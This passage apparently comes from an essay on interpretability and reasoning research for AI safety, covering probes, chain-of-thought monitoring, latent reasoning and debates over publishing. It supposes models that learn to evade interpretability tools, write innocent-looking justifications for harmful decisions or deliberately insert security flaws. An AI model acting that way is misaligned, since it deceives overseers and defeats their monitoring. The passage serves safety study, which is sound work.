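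Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools must take little compute because they run at every step, while a final test can use slow and thorough ones. The separation would be imperfect, as Goodfire acknowledges, because many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that learned to evade one tool might evade several.

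### What reasoning research returns to safety

A probe that saves few tokens can still show when a model's written reasoning is misleading. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes kept weighing the options in its text even though a probe predicted the model's final choice with high confidence from the first step. A person reading only the text would have thought the model was undecided.

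On a multiple-choice test, this mostly wastes tokens. It would matter more if a model had already decided to take a harmful action and then wrote an innocent-looking justification. The same kind of probe might help there, but it would need training examples of such decisions, which are much harder to collect than multiple-choice answers. A probe's prediction also doesn't prove what a model believes.

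Some of the most useful safety research on reasoning doesn't need activations. Google DeepMind's team describes a method for measuring how much one sentence in a trace matters. Researchers cut the trace off just before the sentence and let the model finish the trace 100 times, then do the same with the trace cut off just after the sentence. If the model reaches a certain answer 40 times without the sentence and 85 times with it, the sentence raised the probability of that answer by about 45 percentage points.

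The team wants better ways to investigate cases such as a model inserting a security flaw into a program. Investigators would need to know whether the model was confused or acting deliberately, because the two call for very different responses. Finding the sentences that influenced the decision would be a good start. A developer could use the same method to find sentences that have no effect on the answer, and train the model to leave them out. The method needs 200 completions per sentence, which is far too much compute for live traffic, but it could help select training examples.

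Shortening traces can also make safety work harder. Google DeepMind's team considers monitoring written reasoning surprisingly effective but fragile, and warns that training could break it by putting pressure on what the model writes. A length penalty applies such pressure, although it targets the amount of text rather than its meaning. Early exit affects monitoring less because it leaves everything before the stopping point unchanged. Two methods that save the same number of tokens may therefore leave a monitor with very different amounts of evidence.

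The problem would be worse if models stopped reasoning in words. The team thinks the field will probably move toward latent reasoning, in which a model passes vectors from one step to the next without turning them into text. This could carry more information per step, but it would break monitors that read the trace. Interpretability research might restore some of that monitoring by translating the vectors into language. Success could make developers more willing to adopt latent reasoning, so the same research could improve both safety and capability.

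### Whether to publish

People concerned about AI risk disagree about how freely to publish interpretability research. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, argue that understanding a model better makes it easier to improve, so the research can increase danger as well as reduce it. One of their examples is Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that outperformed its competitors because of a new finding about how model size should grow with computing power. This example is weak because researchers find such patterns by training many models and comparing their performance, without examining activations.

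Mckernon and Shovelain also rank topics by risk. They consider studying an AI system's values much safer than studying its plans, because knowledge of how it plans could help someone improve its planning. Research on reasoning is near the risky end of that scale. They think tools that explain a system to humans are safer than tools that explain it to another AI, which could use them to improve itself.

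Marius Hobbhahn is more optimistic and argues that interpretability tends to favour defenders. He borrows the idea from biosecurity, where better ventilation protects people from a virus without teaching anyone how to make a worse one. He thinks this advantage is clearest for general methods and can be nearly absent for a detailed study of one phenomenon. He worries most about results that let people improve a system without really understanding why they work. A steering vector for shorter reasoning nearly fits that description, since people can use it to cut a third of the text without learning which checks were necessary.

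Nicholas Kross would judge a project by whether it gives humans more control. He considers research dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models more efficient to train. Research that helps people steer a model is less dangerous in his view. These rules don't settle whether a vector that shortens reasoning is dangerous, because it gives the developer more control and also makes the model cheaper to run. Kross acknowledges that interpretability results have often been ignored or of little practical use, which reduces both the danger and the benefit.

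Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He guesses that the field isn't yet close to major capability gains, but if it succeeds, he expects it to begin "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us" (quoted by Mckernon and Shovelain). He would prefer researchers at different organisations to share such results privately, after committing not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks keeping direct capabilities research private is much more important.

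A more confident view is that transparency research has almost no side effects on capabilities. One defender of this view challenged critics to name one major advance it had decisively influenced, and argued that researchers can check for side effects by measuring safety and general ability separately. A critic named Hyena, the successor to H3, which cites research on induction heads. The critic added that interpretability is supposed to help people build more reliable systems, so it would be strange if it never made those systems more useful. Measuring safety and ability separately is a good way to detect immediate effects on one model, but it can't detect an idea that leads someone else to design a better architecture two years later.

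Some people see commercial use as an advantage because companies have a reason to build interpretable systems if those systems are worth more money. If interpretability never helps a product, companies may give up what little interpretability their models have for a small gain, for example by switching to latent reasoning. Goodfire provides some support for this argument, since Balsam points out in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that the company sells monitoring tools and would destroy part of its own business if its training methods made models impossible to monitor.

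But commercial value doesn't necessarily protect the features of a model that matter for safety. A company that used a probe to stop traces early would have a reason to maintain that probe, but not to keep the written reasoning honest. Commercial value also discourages publication. McGrath says Goodfire withholds some results for business reasons, and also so it can retreat if a technique turns out to be dangerous.

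If safety researchers left interpretability, the field wouldn't necessarily slow down. Mckernon and Shovelain recognise that companies might continue the work less cautiously. But they suspect that commercially minded researchers already vastly outnumber safety-minded ones, so if the safety-minded researchers left, it might make little difference to interpretability and help other areas of safety.

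Keeping methods that shorten reasoning secret would achieve little at present, because developers can already read detailed recipes for length penalties and stopping rules. A new steering vector would have to beat those to give anyone an advantage. Publishing the same research can also help others detect reasoning traces that misrepresent the answer a model has already reached. The argument for caution is stronger for a reward that is easy to compute on tasks that otherwise take a lot of work to grade, or for a way to learn much more from each training example, because developers have fewer good substitutes for these.
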